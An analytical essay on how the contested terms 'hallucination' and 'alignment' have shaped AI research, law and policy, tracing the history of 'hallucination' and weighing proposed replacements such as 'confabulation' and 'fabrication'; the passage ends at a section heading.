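# How contested terms such as hallucination and alignment shaped AI research and policy

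## What makes a technical term contested, and how its effects can be traced

Artificial intelligence has borrowed much of its vocabulary. "Hallucination" comes from medicine and psychology, and is now the common name for false or unsupported content that an AI system presents as fact. "Alignment" is an everyday word for putting things in line, and in AI it roughly means making a system's behaviour or goals agree with some target. People in laboratories, ministries and courts use both words daily but disagree about what they cover. Some critics believe such words have steered research and policy, though the same work might have gone ahead, and the same rules passed, under any other name.

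A recent English court case shows why it can matter what a false citation is called. On 29 October 2026 two High Court judges ruled on a challenge to the prosecution of a child. According to Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026), a senior prosecutor at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), the main public prosecutor in England and Wales, relied three times on a Court of Appeal judgment called *R v J* when writing up the decision to continue, and gave a year and a case number for it. No such judgment exists. The prosecutor called the citation an error and said that the intended case was *R v JTB*, a real House of Lords decision of 2009. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges spoke of a "non-existent case" and found the explanation "unsatisfactory", without setting out how the citation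 had got there. The Guardian understood that it came from an AI response to an internet search. In the few lines of the newspaper's story quoted in guestposter's *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (2026), the journalists write of an "imaginary" precedent, an "error", an "entirely made-up case" and "AI hallucinations".

These words lead people to different guesses about what went wrong. Someone who hears "hallucination" will probably look for the cause inside the machine, and may see the prosecutor as its victim. "Error" suggests a human slip that a careful colleague would have caught. "Fabrication" makes people ask who made the citation up, and whether they meant to. Calling it a "product defect" suggests that the company that built the system bears some responsibility. Two of these framings appeared in an American case. A federal judge found that a lawyer had relied on "inaccurate and fictitious"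 citations, barred the lawyer from representing the plaintiffs and ordered payment of up to $10,000 in costs, while Law360 titled its story *AI Mishap Has Judge Questioning 'Our Collective Character'*. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes a pending Illinois suit that seeks to hold an AI company liable for legal briefs its chatbot helped to write, although the claim rests on a law against practising without a licence and not on product defect.

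In the English case, though, the vocabulary had no visible effect on the result. The judges asked whether the legal principles in the prosecutor's record were wrong, whatever their source, and decided they were not.

### How a language model produces text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. To write, the model picks a likely token, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The probabilities come from training, in which the developer runs the model over a vast body of text, compares its prediction at each point with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the model's internal numbers to make that token slightly more probable.

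This procedure favours text that resembles what people write. Much of what people write is true, so a well-trained model produces many true statements. But picking a token does not involve checking a register of court judgments. Case citations follow a rigid pattern of names, year, court and number, and a model can complete the pattern whether or not the judgment exists.

Many current products search the web first and give the model the pages they find. This helps, but the model can now go wrong in two ways, by departing from a correct page or by accurately repeating a mistaken one. Researchers call agreement with the given source faithfulness, and agreement with facts about the world factuality. Much of the argument over "hallucination" arises because some people use the word for a lack of faithfulness and others for a lack of factuality.

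After this first stage, a model can continue text, which is not the same as answering a question well or declining to answer. So developers train it further on human judgements. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) lists the usual kinds: people pick the more helpful of several outputs, write a good answer, edit a poor one, or explain what is wrong with it. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use the comparisons to train a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher on the second model.

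The instructions given to raters therefore matter a great deal. Kirk and colleagues quote one set, written for a question-answering system, that required raters to weigh "whether or not the answer contains unsupported information" against other faults in an order of priority that somebody had to choose and fix in advance. They compare "alignment" to what political theorists call an empty signifier, because almost everyone can agree to it while it stays abstract. Once a team has to collect data, its members must decide which behaviours count and, in practice, whose view of those behaviours counts.

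### Why a name might matter in research

The oldest relevant warning comes from within the field. In *Artificial intelligence meets natural stupidity*, McDermott (1976) objected to programmers giving parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL, which he called "wishful mnemonics". A researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what still needs to be shown, and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott proposed calling the loop G0034 instead and seeing whether anyone could still be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

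Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, extends the point to benchmarks, the standard tests on which researchers compare systems. Their makers tend to name them after the skill they hope to test. When programs outscored people on datasets with "reading comprehension" or "language understanding" in the title, news outlets ran headlines that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Mitchell argues that such words mislead the public and can also unconsciously shape how experts think, so they are more than harmless shorthand. The headlines partly support the claim about the public, though a score above the human one would have made news under almost any name. For the claim about experts, Mitchell quotes executives and researchers, one of whom described a Go-playing program as having "thought" it would win. These quotations are evidence of how experts talk, but it is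 much harder to establish whether the talk changed what they believed.

If McDermott's warning holds for disputed terms, people will credit a system with whatever faculty its name presupposes, and their confidence will drop if the name is replaced with a neutral one. "Hallucination" presupposes perception, because only something that perceives can misperceive, even though the word names a failure and McDermott was worried about names that overstated a system's abilities. If he is right, people who use the word should tend to picture a system that normally sees the facts and occasionally gets them wrong.

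In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) call a new technical term a "suggestive definition" when its everyday meaning brings in connotations that nobody has argued for. Their examples include "curiosity" and "fear" as names for training techniques, and "thought vectors" for a component of a model. Once such a term has a technical meaning, later researchers will confuse readers whether they adopt it or replace it, though in different ways. The term is therefore likely to stay in use even if most people in the field accept good objections to it.

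Lipton and Steinhardt also predict that readers outside the field will be misled. Researchers on fairness in machine learning took "disparate impact", the name of a complex legal doctrine, and applied it to simple equations about a model's outputs. Lipton and Steinhardt think this left policymakers misinformed about how easily engineers can build ethical aims into a system. They also worry that researchers can make an unsolved task look solved by giving its name to an easier one. They acknowledge that they are arguing from chosen examples, some of them from their own earlier papers. They wrote the paper to start a discussion, and they only speculate that the habits are getting worse. They also defend vague words in some roles, since "artificial intelligence" may be a good name for a university department even if it is a poor term to put in an equation.

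McDermott, Lipton and Steinhardt all treat a bad term as something that more care would fix. The philosopher W. B. Gallie thought that for some concepts this was a mistake. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, had in mind words like "art" and "democracy", over which people argue endlessly and yet not foolishly. Such disputes, in Gallie's view, cannot be resolved by argument, and are still "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence". An essentially contested concept has these features:

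- It is appraisive, meaning that to apply it is to credit somebody with a valued achievement.
- The achievement has several parts, though people value it as a whole.
- People can reasonably rank those parts in different orders.
- The achievement is open: circumstances may change what counts as a case of it, in ways nobody can predict.
- Each side knows that others contest its use, and has some appreciation of their criteria.

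Gallie's illustration is an imaginary championship in a game like skittles, with no points and no judges. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, another for spin. Each team's supporters call it "the champions" and try to win over the other supporters. They are arguing about what counts as playing well as much as about which team plays well.

Gallie argues that the teams share a game if they all developed their styles by imitating the same exemplar, an original team or tradition, and if every side accepts its way of playing as the way to play but weighs its features differently. This is his answer to the objection that the teams may be playing different games under one name. In that case the dispute is a muddle, and using a separate word for each game would end it.

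Gallie's conditions help sort disputed terms, and they seem to separate the two main words in this history. "Alignment" meets most of them, because calling a system aligned is praise and people rank the components of good behaviour differently. But there is no existing system that all parties accept as aligned, and without a shared exemplar they may be arguing about different concepts. "Hallucination" names a fault, so it fits poorly with the first condition, that the term express praise, and some of the disagreement about it looks like plain ambiguity. Pearson (2024), in *Why “Hallucination”?*, found that researchers in image processing used the word for a deliberate and useful step, filling in plausible detail, while researchers in text processing used it for a kind of mistake. Separate names would resolve that ambiguity. If Gallie is right, no definition of alignment, however carefully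 drafted, will settle the dispute over that term.

### From a word to a rule

A term has effects outside conversation only if people act on it. The most plausible route starts when enough researchers use the term that newcomers pick it up as the normal one. To study the thing it names, someone then needs an operational definition, which states how to count or measure it. "False content", for example, might become the share of sentences in a summary that a rater cannot find support for in the original. Other researchers turn that procedure into a benchmark with a public ranking, and developers start to train their models for the score. The choice of words could change a model at this step, because anything the definition leaves out is also missing from the score.

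Researchers who use the same tests can form a community with its own workshops and citation habits. Funders write the term into calls for proposals, and ministers use it to name institutes. Finally, officials and legislators use it in guidance or law, where its meaning may determine who has which obligations.

A change in funding can easily come before a change in terminology. Mitchell quotes McDermott's 1984 warning about what would happen if AI funding collapsed: everybody "hurriedly changes the names of their research projects to something else". Mitchell, who finished a doctorate in 1990, was advised to keep the term "artificial intelligence" off job applications. In episodes like these, researchers change the label in response to funding while the research itself may hardly change, which is the reverse of what critics of AI vocabulary usually have in mind.

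### Telling a cause from a companion

When a term spreads and something else then changes, that is weak evidence that the term caused the change, because a third factor may have caused both. Four checks make this evidence stronger, and later sections apply them wherever the sources allow.

One way to test a claim about a term is to check the order of events. Critics of "hallucination" have pointed out that the word suits companies because it makes false output sound like an occasional lapse in a generally reliable system, and some have inferred that this is why it was chosen. Pearson, who shares their distrust of the industry, found the word in a 1982 report on text analysis and a 1985 thesis on fingerprint images, decades before companies were selling chatbots. Convenience to today's companies therefore cannot explain why researchers coined the term. It might still explain why companies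 were happy to keep it, but that is a separate claim that has to be checked against later dates.

Stated reasons are another kind of evidence. The most useful documents are those in which people say that the word, or a particular definition of it, led to their decision. For example, a benchmark paper might exclude a class of errors because they fall outside "hallucination", or a funding call might rule out proposals because they are not "alignment". Such statements need some caution because people tidy up their reasons afterwards. Many decisions also leave no record of the reasons for them.

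A comparison case, in which people handled much the same thing under another word, would be stronger evidence than either. The CPS provides a rough one. Rose reports that in July 2026 it admitted putting AI-generated cases before the High Court in an extradition appeal, and the word used was "hallucinated". In October the prosecutor's word was "error". Neither citation problem changed the outcome. The two cases differ in many other ways, so the comparison proves very little, but it is the right kind of evidence, and so far it does not suggest that the label made a difference.

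The last check is for rival causes, and a major one here is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022. Within months, far more people were using language models, running into false answers, publishing papers about them and asking governments to respond. Kirk and colleagues, writing in 2023, remarked on the unprecedented attention that "alignment" had attracted in the previous year. Anyone claiming that a word drove research or rules from 2023 onward has to show an effect that ChatGPT's release would not have produced anyway.

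### The trouble with counting keywords

Much of the evidence about these words consists of counts: how many papers contain "hallucination" or "alignment" in each year. Such counts nearly always go up, and they mix several kinds of growth. Let *N* be the number of AI papers in a year, *s* the share of them that study a given subject, and *u* the share of those that use a particular label for it. Let *m* be the number of papers in which the word turns up with some other meaning. The count is then

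*C* = *N* × *s* × *u* + *m*

This example uses invented figures and ignores *m* for now. In the first year there are 10,000 papers, of which 2% study false output. Of those, 10% call it hallucination, so a search for the word finds 20. Some years later there are 30,000 papers and still 2% study false output, but 60% of those use the word, so the search finds 360. The count has grown eighteenfold, while research on the subject has only tripled and its share of the field is unchanged.

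Both changes in that example are plausible. *Position* (2024), a paper about exaggerated claims of general machine intelligence, cites figures showing a boom in AI publications overall, which alone would raise the count for almost any term. Mitchell's job applications are a case where *u* fell while the work stayed the same.

The other meanings can also be a serious nuisance. Lipton and Steinhardt give the example of "deconvolution", which names a precise mathematical operation. Deep-learning researchers began using the word for a different operation, so a paper containing it may be about either. "Covariate shift" also took on another meaning after an influential paper used it loosely. By 2018, that paper was the first Google Scholar result for the term.

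Dividing by the total number of papers accounts for *N*, and reading a sample of the matches gives an estimate of *m*. Separating *s* from *u* is harder because it requires finding papers that study the same thing without using the word, which a search for the word misses.

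## How "hallucination" came to mean a false statement by a language model

Computer scientists have used "hallucination" to mean adding plausible detail to an image, translating or summarising a text unfaithfully, and stating something false about the world. They adopted these meanings in roughly that order, and none has completely disappeared. The earliest known use in the field had a different meaning.

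Pearson's account of the word's history discusses a 1982 report on automatic summarising, in which John Tait described a fault in FRUMP, an early program for parsing text. FRUMP compared incoming text with patterns it expected, and sometimes found a match regardless of the text's content. Tait called this "the hallucination of matches". His use is closer to the psychological meaning than most later ones, because the error lay in how the program took in its input. Tait argued that a program that completely misread a text and gave no sign of difficulty did not deserve to be called robust, and would probably do better to produce no analysis at all.

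### Inventing detail on purpose

Eric Mjolsness's 1985 thesis used the same word for something deliberate. Mjolsness wanted to clean up images of fingerprints so that a computer could match them more easily. The first step, which Mjolsness called "hallucination", was to build a neural network (a program that learns patterns by adjusting many internal numbers) that turned random input into clean, fingerprint-like patterns. The second was to modify the network so that a noisy print produced a similar print without the noise.

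Simon Baker and Takeo Kanade applied the word to faces in a 1999 paper and a 2000 conference presentation called "Hallucinating Faces". A tiny, blurred photograph does not contain enough information to determine what a larger one would look like, because many different sharp faces would shrink to the same few pixels. Their algorithm added detail typical of faces, and they wrote that the extra pixels are "in effect, hallucinated". Pearson points out that the method works on badly degraded pictures because it pushes every input towards a face. The word therefore covered everything the algorithm added, whether or not it matched the real person.

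Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, credit Baker and Kanade with the first use of "hallucination" in computer vision, although Mjolsness had applied the word to images fourteen years earlier. They list other techniques also called hallucination, such as filling in missing parts of a picture, and describe this kind of hallucination as "something we take advantage of rather than avoid".

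### Departing from a source

"Hallucination" took on a negative meaning when researchers applied it to programs that caption images. Rohrbach and colleagues (2018) used "object hallucination" for naming things that are not in the picture, and devised a metric called CHAIR to count such cases. Object detection researchers used the word similarly, for programs that report a nonexistent object where one would be expected.

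If a program captions a photograph of a kitchen and mentions a sink that is not there, it has filled in what is typical, much as Baker and Kanade's algorithm does. "Hallucination" became a negative word in captioning mainly because people want invented detail when they enlarge a blurry face but not when they ask for a caption.

As developers moved to neural networks for translation, Koehn and Knowles (2017) warned that the output was "often quite fluent but entirely unrelated to the input". *AI Hallucinations* (Maleki, Padmanabhan and Dutta, 2024) treats this as an early description of hallucination. Lee and colleagues, some of them at Google, used the word itself in a 2018 conference paper and warned that even occasional hallucinations could give users "a false sense of confidence". Fluent output does not alert the reader to errors as garbled output does, and Tait had made much the same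 objection to FRUMP.

Most translation researchers used "hallucination" only for output with no connection to the original text. They already called ordinary errors, such as giving the wrong day of the week, mistranslations.

Researchers on summarisation needed something broader. Their systems wrote new sentences about a document, and a sentence could be closely related to the document and still not follow from it. Ji and colleagues cite Maynez and colleagues (2020) for the use of "hallucination" to cover text that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source. They also adopt a division from that paper and others:

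- An *intrinsic* hallucination contradicts the source. In their example, the source reports that US regulators approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and the summary reads "The first Ebola vaccine was approved in 2021."
- An *extrinsic* hallucination is something that the source neither supports nor contradicts. Here a report about the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine yields the summary "China has already started clinical trials of the COVID-19 vaccine", although the report does not mention China.

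The second summary might well be true. Ji and colleagues accept that an extrinsic hallucination can be correct and can even help by supplying background the reader lacks. Most researchers still treated such hallucinations with caution because nobody could check them against the document.

Such additions can come from the training data. Developers often built large datasets by automatically pairing existing texts, such as a table of match statistics and a news report of the match. The human-written report might contain facts that are not in the table. A model trained on thousands of such pairs learns to add facts that the input doesn't support, so some of what researchers called hallucination was a fairly accurate imitation of what people had written.

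### Contradicting the world

As long as there is a source, "unfaithful to the source" and "false" are different faults:

| Output | Unfaithful to the source? | False about the world? |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a correct source | No | No |
| Repeats a mistaken source | No | Yes |
| Adds a true fact that is not in the source | Yes | No |
| Adds a false claim that is not in the source | Yes | Yes |

Maynez and colleagues distinguished faithfulness from factuality. But Dong and colleagues judged factual correctness against the source document, which makes the two words mean the same thing. Ji and colleagues kept Maynez's distinction and treated hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness.

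A system that answers general questions may have no source document to be unfaithful to. Ji and colleagues report in their survey that research on such systems mostly treated world knowledge as the source. On that reading, an unfaithful answer is a false one, so the meaning of "hallucination" changed without anyone rewriting its definition.

People can prompt language models to reproduce email addresses and phone numbers from the training text. Ji and colleagues also count this as a form of hallucination, because the details do not appear in the input. Most people would now call it a leak, since the details are real.

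Some people were already using the word without any source in mind. In a 2015 blog post, Andrej Karpathy, later a founding member of OpenAI, described a small text-generating network that "hallucinated" plausible web addresses and mathematical proofs. When Meta released its BlenderBot 2 chatbot in July 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, it warned of hallucinations. It defined them as "confident statements that are not true", which is the current popular meaning.

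ChatGPT's release in November 2022 made this meaning the usual one. Most users typed a question without attaching a document, so they could only check an answer against facts about the world. Maleki and colleagues found hardly any definitions of AI hallucination outside computer science before the release, but researchers in medicine and other fields began to write their own afterwards. Dictionary.com recorded a 46% rise in searches for "hallucinate" over the year, and the Cambridge Dictionary added the AI sense in 2023.

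The meaning has kept broadening since. In May 2023 OpenAI described hallucination both as "a tendency to invent facts in moments of uncertainty" and as "a model's logical mistakes". The second description covers a faulty step in a proof, even if the model invented no fact. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (Müller, Steiger and colleagues, 2026) counts fluent output as hallucination if it is incorrect, weakly grounded, incoherent or misleading.

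The meanings of the technical subtypes have changed too. Müller and colleagues cite the survey by Ji and colleagues for intrinsic hallucination, but describe it as "arising from internal inconsistency". The original example, a summary that gives the wrong year for a vaccine, would no longer qualify because the summary is consistent with itself. Other researchers want to narrow the term "hallucination", but *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) found that only 35% of the recent papers it examined define it as a confident or plausible error.

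### Two audits of the definitions

To collect the definitions systematically, Maleki and colleagues searched fourteen databases for work published between January 2013 and the start of October 2023. They went through the 3,753 results by hand and found 333 that defined hallucination for language models, either directly or through a paper they cited.

The 9% figure is not the share of papers on the subject that define the term, because the searches also picked up articles that mention AI but use "hallucination" in its psychiatric sense. The mix of databases also affects the figure. PLOS, a publisher with many medical and biological journals, supplied 885 of the records, while the preprint server arXiv, where much AI research first appears, supplied 40. Maleki and colleagues also adjusted their search terms from one database to the next and left out "face hallucination", so their collection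 cannot show how common the older, positive sense still is. It is most useful as a catalogue of how people in many fields explain the term.

The definitions that Maleki and colleagues collected are inconsistent. Even within translation, some researchers described hallucinated text as "fluent but inadequate" and others as abnormal and unrelated to the input. Across applications, the definitions ranged from departing from established knowledge to being fictional or nonsensical. Maleki and colleagues used ChatGPT, which can itself produce false statements, to extract the key points of the definitions, but they print all 333 in an appendix. They also gathered the replacements critics had proposed, including "confabulation", "delusion" and "fact fabrication". Four of the papers that proposed a replacement did not define the new term either.

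Venkit and colleagues (2024) studied only natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language. They audited 103 publications and surveyed 171 practitioners. According to Müller and colleagues' summary, definitions had drifted in this field too, and researchers' definitions did not match what affected users experienced. Kim and colleagues cite the same study as finding that the proportion of papers defining the term had fallen steadily since 2021, and that 40.46% of respondents preferred "fabrication".

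The share of papers that define "hallucination" is falling, probably because researchers assume a shared meaning that does not exist. The definitions they do write down disagree. Chemists, by contrast, can leave "acid" undefined in a paper because most of them would give compatible definitions if asked.

The preference for "fabrication" is harder to interpret. People with strong views about a word are probably more willing to answer a survey about it, so 40% may be an overestimate. Still, 40% is a large minority for a word that has not replaced "hallucination".

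### How much of the growth belongs to the word

Research on hallucination has grown along with research on language models in general. *Analyzing 16,193 LLM Papers for Fun and Profits* (2025) counts 503 computer-science papers related to large language models (LLMs) in 2019 and 7,109 in 2024. The study used a language model to identify the papers from a description of the subject, because a fixed list of keywords would miss some.

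In *LLLMs*, Kostikova, Wang and colleagues (2025) measured how much of this research was about hallucination. They began with nearly 250,000 papers from arXiv and from leading conferences and journals, most of them run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). A keyword filter and then a language model picked out 14,648 papers that discuss the limitations of language models, and another program sorted these by topic. An arXiv paper counted as being about hallucination if its text mentioned inaccurate or fabricated output, whatever term its author used.

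| Year | LLM papers, first source | Hallucination as a share of LLM papers, arXiv | The same share, ACL set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,027 | 1.28% | 3.2% |
| 2023 | 3,854 | 4.14% | 5.2% |
| 2024 | 7,109 | 4.64% | 7.2% |

Between 2022 and 2024 the number of language-model papers grew about 3.5 times. Hallucination's share of them grew about 3.6 times on arXiv and 2.25 times in the ACL set. Multiplied together, these figures imply that papers on the subject increased roughly eightfold to thirteenfold, though the estimate is imprecise because the paper counts and the shares come from different collections. A simple count of papers on hallucination would therefore overstate the increase in attention by a factor of three or four. On arXiv nearly all of the increase in share came in 2023, and the share fell to 4.40% in early 2025.

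Kostikova and colleagues also grouped the papers in this dataset by similarity of wording and listed the most common terms in each group. In the group about false or unfaithful output, "hallucination" appears in 95% of the arXiv papers and 73% of the ACL ones, while "unfaithful" appears in 4% of the ACL papers. The figures for "hallucination" are probably too high, because the researchers had added keyphrases written by GPT-4o to each text, and a paper that avoided the word was less likely to end up in the group. Even so, by this period no other term seems to have rivaled it among people studying the problem.

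The memorable name "hallucination" may have drawn some researchers to the subject, but publication figures cannot isolate its effect. In 2023, hallucination's share of arXiv language-model papers rose by 223%, the largest rise of any limitation that Kostikova and colleagues tracked. Shares also rose for problems with duller names, by 163% for "security risks" and 102% for difficulties with alignment. Among papers on limitations alone, hallucination's upward trend on arXiv was statistically significant under one method of sorting the papers but not under the other. ChatGPT's release would explain most of this pattern, because it exposed millions of people to false answers and gave attackers a popular system to attack.

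The evidence that the label spreads into new areas is slightly better. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) counts 5 publications on hallucination in computer code in 2023, 20 in 2024 and 13 in the first half of 2025. Researchers adopted the term even though programmers already had many words for faulty code. But the numbers are very small, and some of these papers may well describe a kind of fault for which "bug" is too general.

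### Why this word and not another

The best-known explanation, from the writer Naomi Klein, is that the word flatters the industry. Klein writes that "architects and boosters of generative AI have settled on" the term, which lets them admit that the machines are fallible while feeding the mythology around them. Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu likewise object that the word makes false output sound like a lapse.

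Pearson suspected confirmation bias in finding Klein's argument so satisfying, and looked into the word's origins. Tait and Mjolsness had used it decades before Karpathy's blog post and the 2018 translation paper, the sources that Ben Zimmer, a linguist who writes for *The Wall Street Journal*, had pointed to. Zimmer's sources would fit the industry explanation, since Karpathy later helped found OpenAI and the translation team was connected to Google. The earlier use leaves a weaker possibility, which Pearson does not rule out, that promoters later exploited an existing word.

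The evidence for the weaker version is mixed. The 2018 paper mentions the loss of users' trust before the danger of a wrong translation, which Pearson reads as a sign of commercial worry. But a company looking for a euphemism would probably not have defined the word, as Meta did, as confident statements that are not true. *New sources of inaccuracy* quotes OpenAI promoting GPT-5 in August 2025 as "significantly less likely to hallucinate" than earlier models. The phrase makes false answers sound like a defect that shrinks with each release. However, "makes fewer errors" would do the same, and Pearson cites no document in which a company compared one word with another.

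A less exciting explanation is that the word was short and vivid and that researchers already used it. Tait and Mjolsness used it within three years of each other for quite different purposes, and Pearson could find no direct citation of Mjolsness in Baker and Kanade's paper. People with different aims seem to have chosen the word independently, probably because it comes to mind easily. Ji and colleagues defend it by arguing that hallucinated text, like a real hallucination, is hard to tell from the real thing at first glance. By the time ChatGPT appeared, their survey had already gathered research under this name from summarisation, dialogue, question answering, translation and several other tasks. A journalist or doctor who asked a specialist what to call a chatbot's false answers would have heard the word straight away.

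Earlier use in the literature cannot fully explain why "hallucination" caught on, because "faithfulness" and "factuality" were there too. Grammar may have helped. A text has to be unfaithful *to* something, so that word became awkward once people were using chatbots without a source document. "Hallucinate" needs no object, so people could keep using it when they began comparing the output with the world instead of a document. "Fabricate" would have worked about as well, but no comparable body of research used it.

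On balance, the second explanation accounts for more of the word's use. It covers the decades before the chatbot industry existed, and it explains why researchers outside the companies use the word as readily as those inside. Companies probably helped spread the term after 2022. Maleki and colleagues note that the press articles they examined were mainly interviews with chief executives of large technology firms, who talked about plans to prevent "hallucination", so many readers may have learned the word from the people selling the product.

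## The arguments for confabulation, fabrication and other replacements

Critics object to "hallucination" on four main grounds: that a language model perceives nothing, that the word stigmatises patients, that it makes false answers sound like occasional lapses, and that it shifts blame from the company to the machine. A replacement can avoid one of these objections and still face another. "Confabulation", for instance, doesn't imply perception, but it is also the name of a symptom, so it is still open to the objection about stigma.

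### Perception

In *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023) argue from psychiatry that a language model cannot hallucinate, because a hallucination is a sensory experience with no external cause and a model has no sensory experiences. They conclude that the model is simply "making things up".

This is hard to fault as an account of the literal meaning, but a metaphor can be useful without being literally true. "Computer virus" is a good term although software has no cells. Whether the comparison with hallucination helps seems to depend on the task. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?* (de Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues, 2026) agrees that a chatbot's errors involve no perception, and classifies them as confabulations. It considers "hallucination" a better fit for speech-recognition systems such as OpenAI's Whisper, which turns recordings into text. Whisper sometimes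 inserts words that nobody spoke. It does this more often when the recording is silent or the speaker is unclear, much as people who hear voices are more likely to find words in ambiguous sounds. Whisper does not hear anything, as the paper stresses, so the likeness is in how it behaves.

If that likeness is enough for Whisper, it is probably enough for some text systems too. A program that summarises a report also has an input, and adding a claim that is not in the report is a lot like adding a word that is not in the recording. Models can also misread questions. In the blog post *“Confabulating” instead of “hallucinating” in ChatGPT and generative AI errors?*, a psychologist argues that none of these errors comes from misperceiving the user's prompt. But Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024), in *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, describe one that apparently did. They asked ChatGPT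 for two times the derivative of 3*x*², and it answered 12 instead of 12*x* because it took the phrase as a request for the second derivative. So the objection is stronger against the popular use of the word, for a chatbot answering without any source, than against the older use for summaries and captions.

### Stigma

Joseph Thornton, a psychiatrist, argued in an August 2023 letter to *JAMA Internal Medicine* that using "hallucination" for a machine's nonsense makes patients who have the symptom seem more ridiculous or frightening, and that people should use one of the other words available. The medical news site AuntMinnie reported the letter, which responded to an article by Teva Brender, a hospital doctor. Brender agreed that the word was stigmatising and "should be abandoned". AuntMinnie traced the chatbot sense of the word to a newspaper article from that February, so some doctors may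 have thought they were objecting to a new usage that they could still stop.

The moral part of this argument is easy to accept. The factual part, that people think worse of patients after reading about hallucinating chatbots, is plausible, but there is no measurement of it in the letters as reported. Thornton's preferred word, "confabulation", is also the name of a symptom, one found in dementia, brain injury and Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to heavy drinking. If borrowing a symptom's name harms patients, "confabulation" would harm a different group of them. It might do less damage for now because fewer people know the word, but it would lose that advantage if the campaign for it succeeded.

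Thornton also wanted to spare AI from stigma, an odd aim for anyone who objects to describing software as a patient. Later, in *A Call to Address AI “Hallucinations”* (2023), Hatem, Simmons and Thornton proposed "AI misinformation", which does not name a symptom.

### Occasional lapses

The third argument is that "hallucination" misrepresents how a language model works. A person who hallucinates usually perceives the world correctly, so the word suggests an interruption, but a language model produces true and false sentences by the same process. The linguist Emily Bender and the researcher Nanna Inie write in *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization* (2026) that there is "no fundamental difference between desirable and undesirable outputs on the system side". On their account, the difference exists only for the people reading.

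A model picks tokens in the same way whether its answer is true or false, but it doesn't follow that nothing inside the system differs. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar and colleagues (2024) asked models the same question repeatedly. Given the same instructions, a model asked which protein the cancer drug sotorasib targets sometimes gave the correct variant and sometimes a different one. Their method uses this kind of variation to identify answers that are likely to be wrong. At least some false answers therefore differ measurably from true ones on the system's side. The method misses false answers that the model gives every time.

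The argument would also rule out reasonable claims about people. As de Boer and colleagues explain, people partly reconstruct their memories, filling in the past from general knowledge of how things usually go, whether or not the result is accurate. Much the same process produces true and false memories, but it still makes sense to say that somebody's memory failed.

### Blame

Readers tend to blame whoever a sentence presents as acting, so "the chatbot hallucinated" should lead them to blame the machine more and the company less. A November 2026 study in the journal *AI and Ethics* makes this objection, according to Simon Fraser University's *‘Glosslighting’ the public* (2026). The study argues that "hallucinations" suggests a simple, human-like mistake and hides a systemic error for which a company should answer. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific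 American article with the same authors as *ChatGPT is bullshit*, makes a similar point about agency and blame.

This is potentially the most serious of the four objections, because a court or legislature might act on a mistaken view of who is responsible. But only experiments can show how the word "hallucinated" affects readers' views of responsibility. People rarely hold someone responsible for hallucinating, so the word might equally lead readers to look for whoever deployed the system.

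*Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025), the closest experiment, gave students at the University of South Carolina a story about "Dr. A.I.", a fictional system that recommended a dangerous home cure for a cold. In the story, several people who followed the advice went to hospital and one died. One version described Dr. A.I. as an agent that "tried" to give accurate advice and "made an error". The other described it as an instrument that a company had designed. Readers then rated the responsibility of the AI, the company and the patients on a scale up to 100. The final sample was 122 people, most of whom said they had little experience with AI.

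| Average responsibility rating | AI as agent (57 readers) | AI as instrument (65 readers) |
|---|---|---|
| The AI | 49.9 | 49.1 |
| The company | 72.1 | 69.3 |

The averages hardly differ. The gap for the company is about an eighth of a standard deviation, in the opposite direction from what critics would predict. The researchers warn that the averages are not very informative because many ratings bunched at 0, 50 and 100, so they relied on a regression that accounted for each reader's experience with AI. In that analysis, agent wording raised the AI's responsibility rating among readers with little experience (*p* = 0.032 for the interaction) and lowered the company's (*p* = 0.036). The researchers suggest that experience protects people from this kind of wording. But the effect on the company's rating, which is the one critics care about, was stronger among the more experienced readers,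 and that fits badly with their explanation. The result is suggestive at best, because the sample is small and the effect appears in the regression but not in the averages. *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought* (Petersen, 2025), a doctoral dissertation on the same kind of wording, reports that it also raises the AI's perceived responsibility for good outcomes.

Experiments on other kinds of wording have given mixed results. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* (2024), which Inie worked on, reports an experiment in which 954 people were randomly given either human-like or plain descriptions of fictitious AI products. Overall, the human-like descriptions did not make people more likely to trust the products, and the type of product seemed to matter more. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports a preregistered experiment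 in which 470 people watched either one of three short videos about language models or no video. Presenting the models as companions changed which mental abilities people thought the models had. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (2021) describes two experiments on terms for decision-making systems and concludes that the choice of term can affect how people evaluate those systems.

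These experiments vary how a text describes a system, but none tests the word "hallucination" by showing readers the same false answer under two different names. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025) asked people how encountering hallucinations had affected their trust. Of the participants, 49% reported no change, 20% a slight fall and 31% a significant one. Some had not heard of the problem and seem to have lost trust during the survey, when they saw an example. Participants were reacting to false answers, and they might well have reacted the same way if the survey had called those answers errors. A direct test would be easy to run. Researchers could give readers the same news story about an invented citation, vary only the noun, and ask whom they blame.

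### Testing the words on three cases

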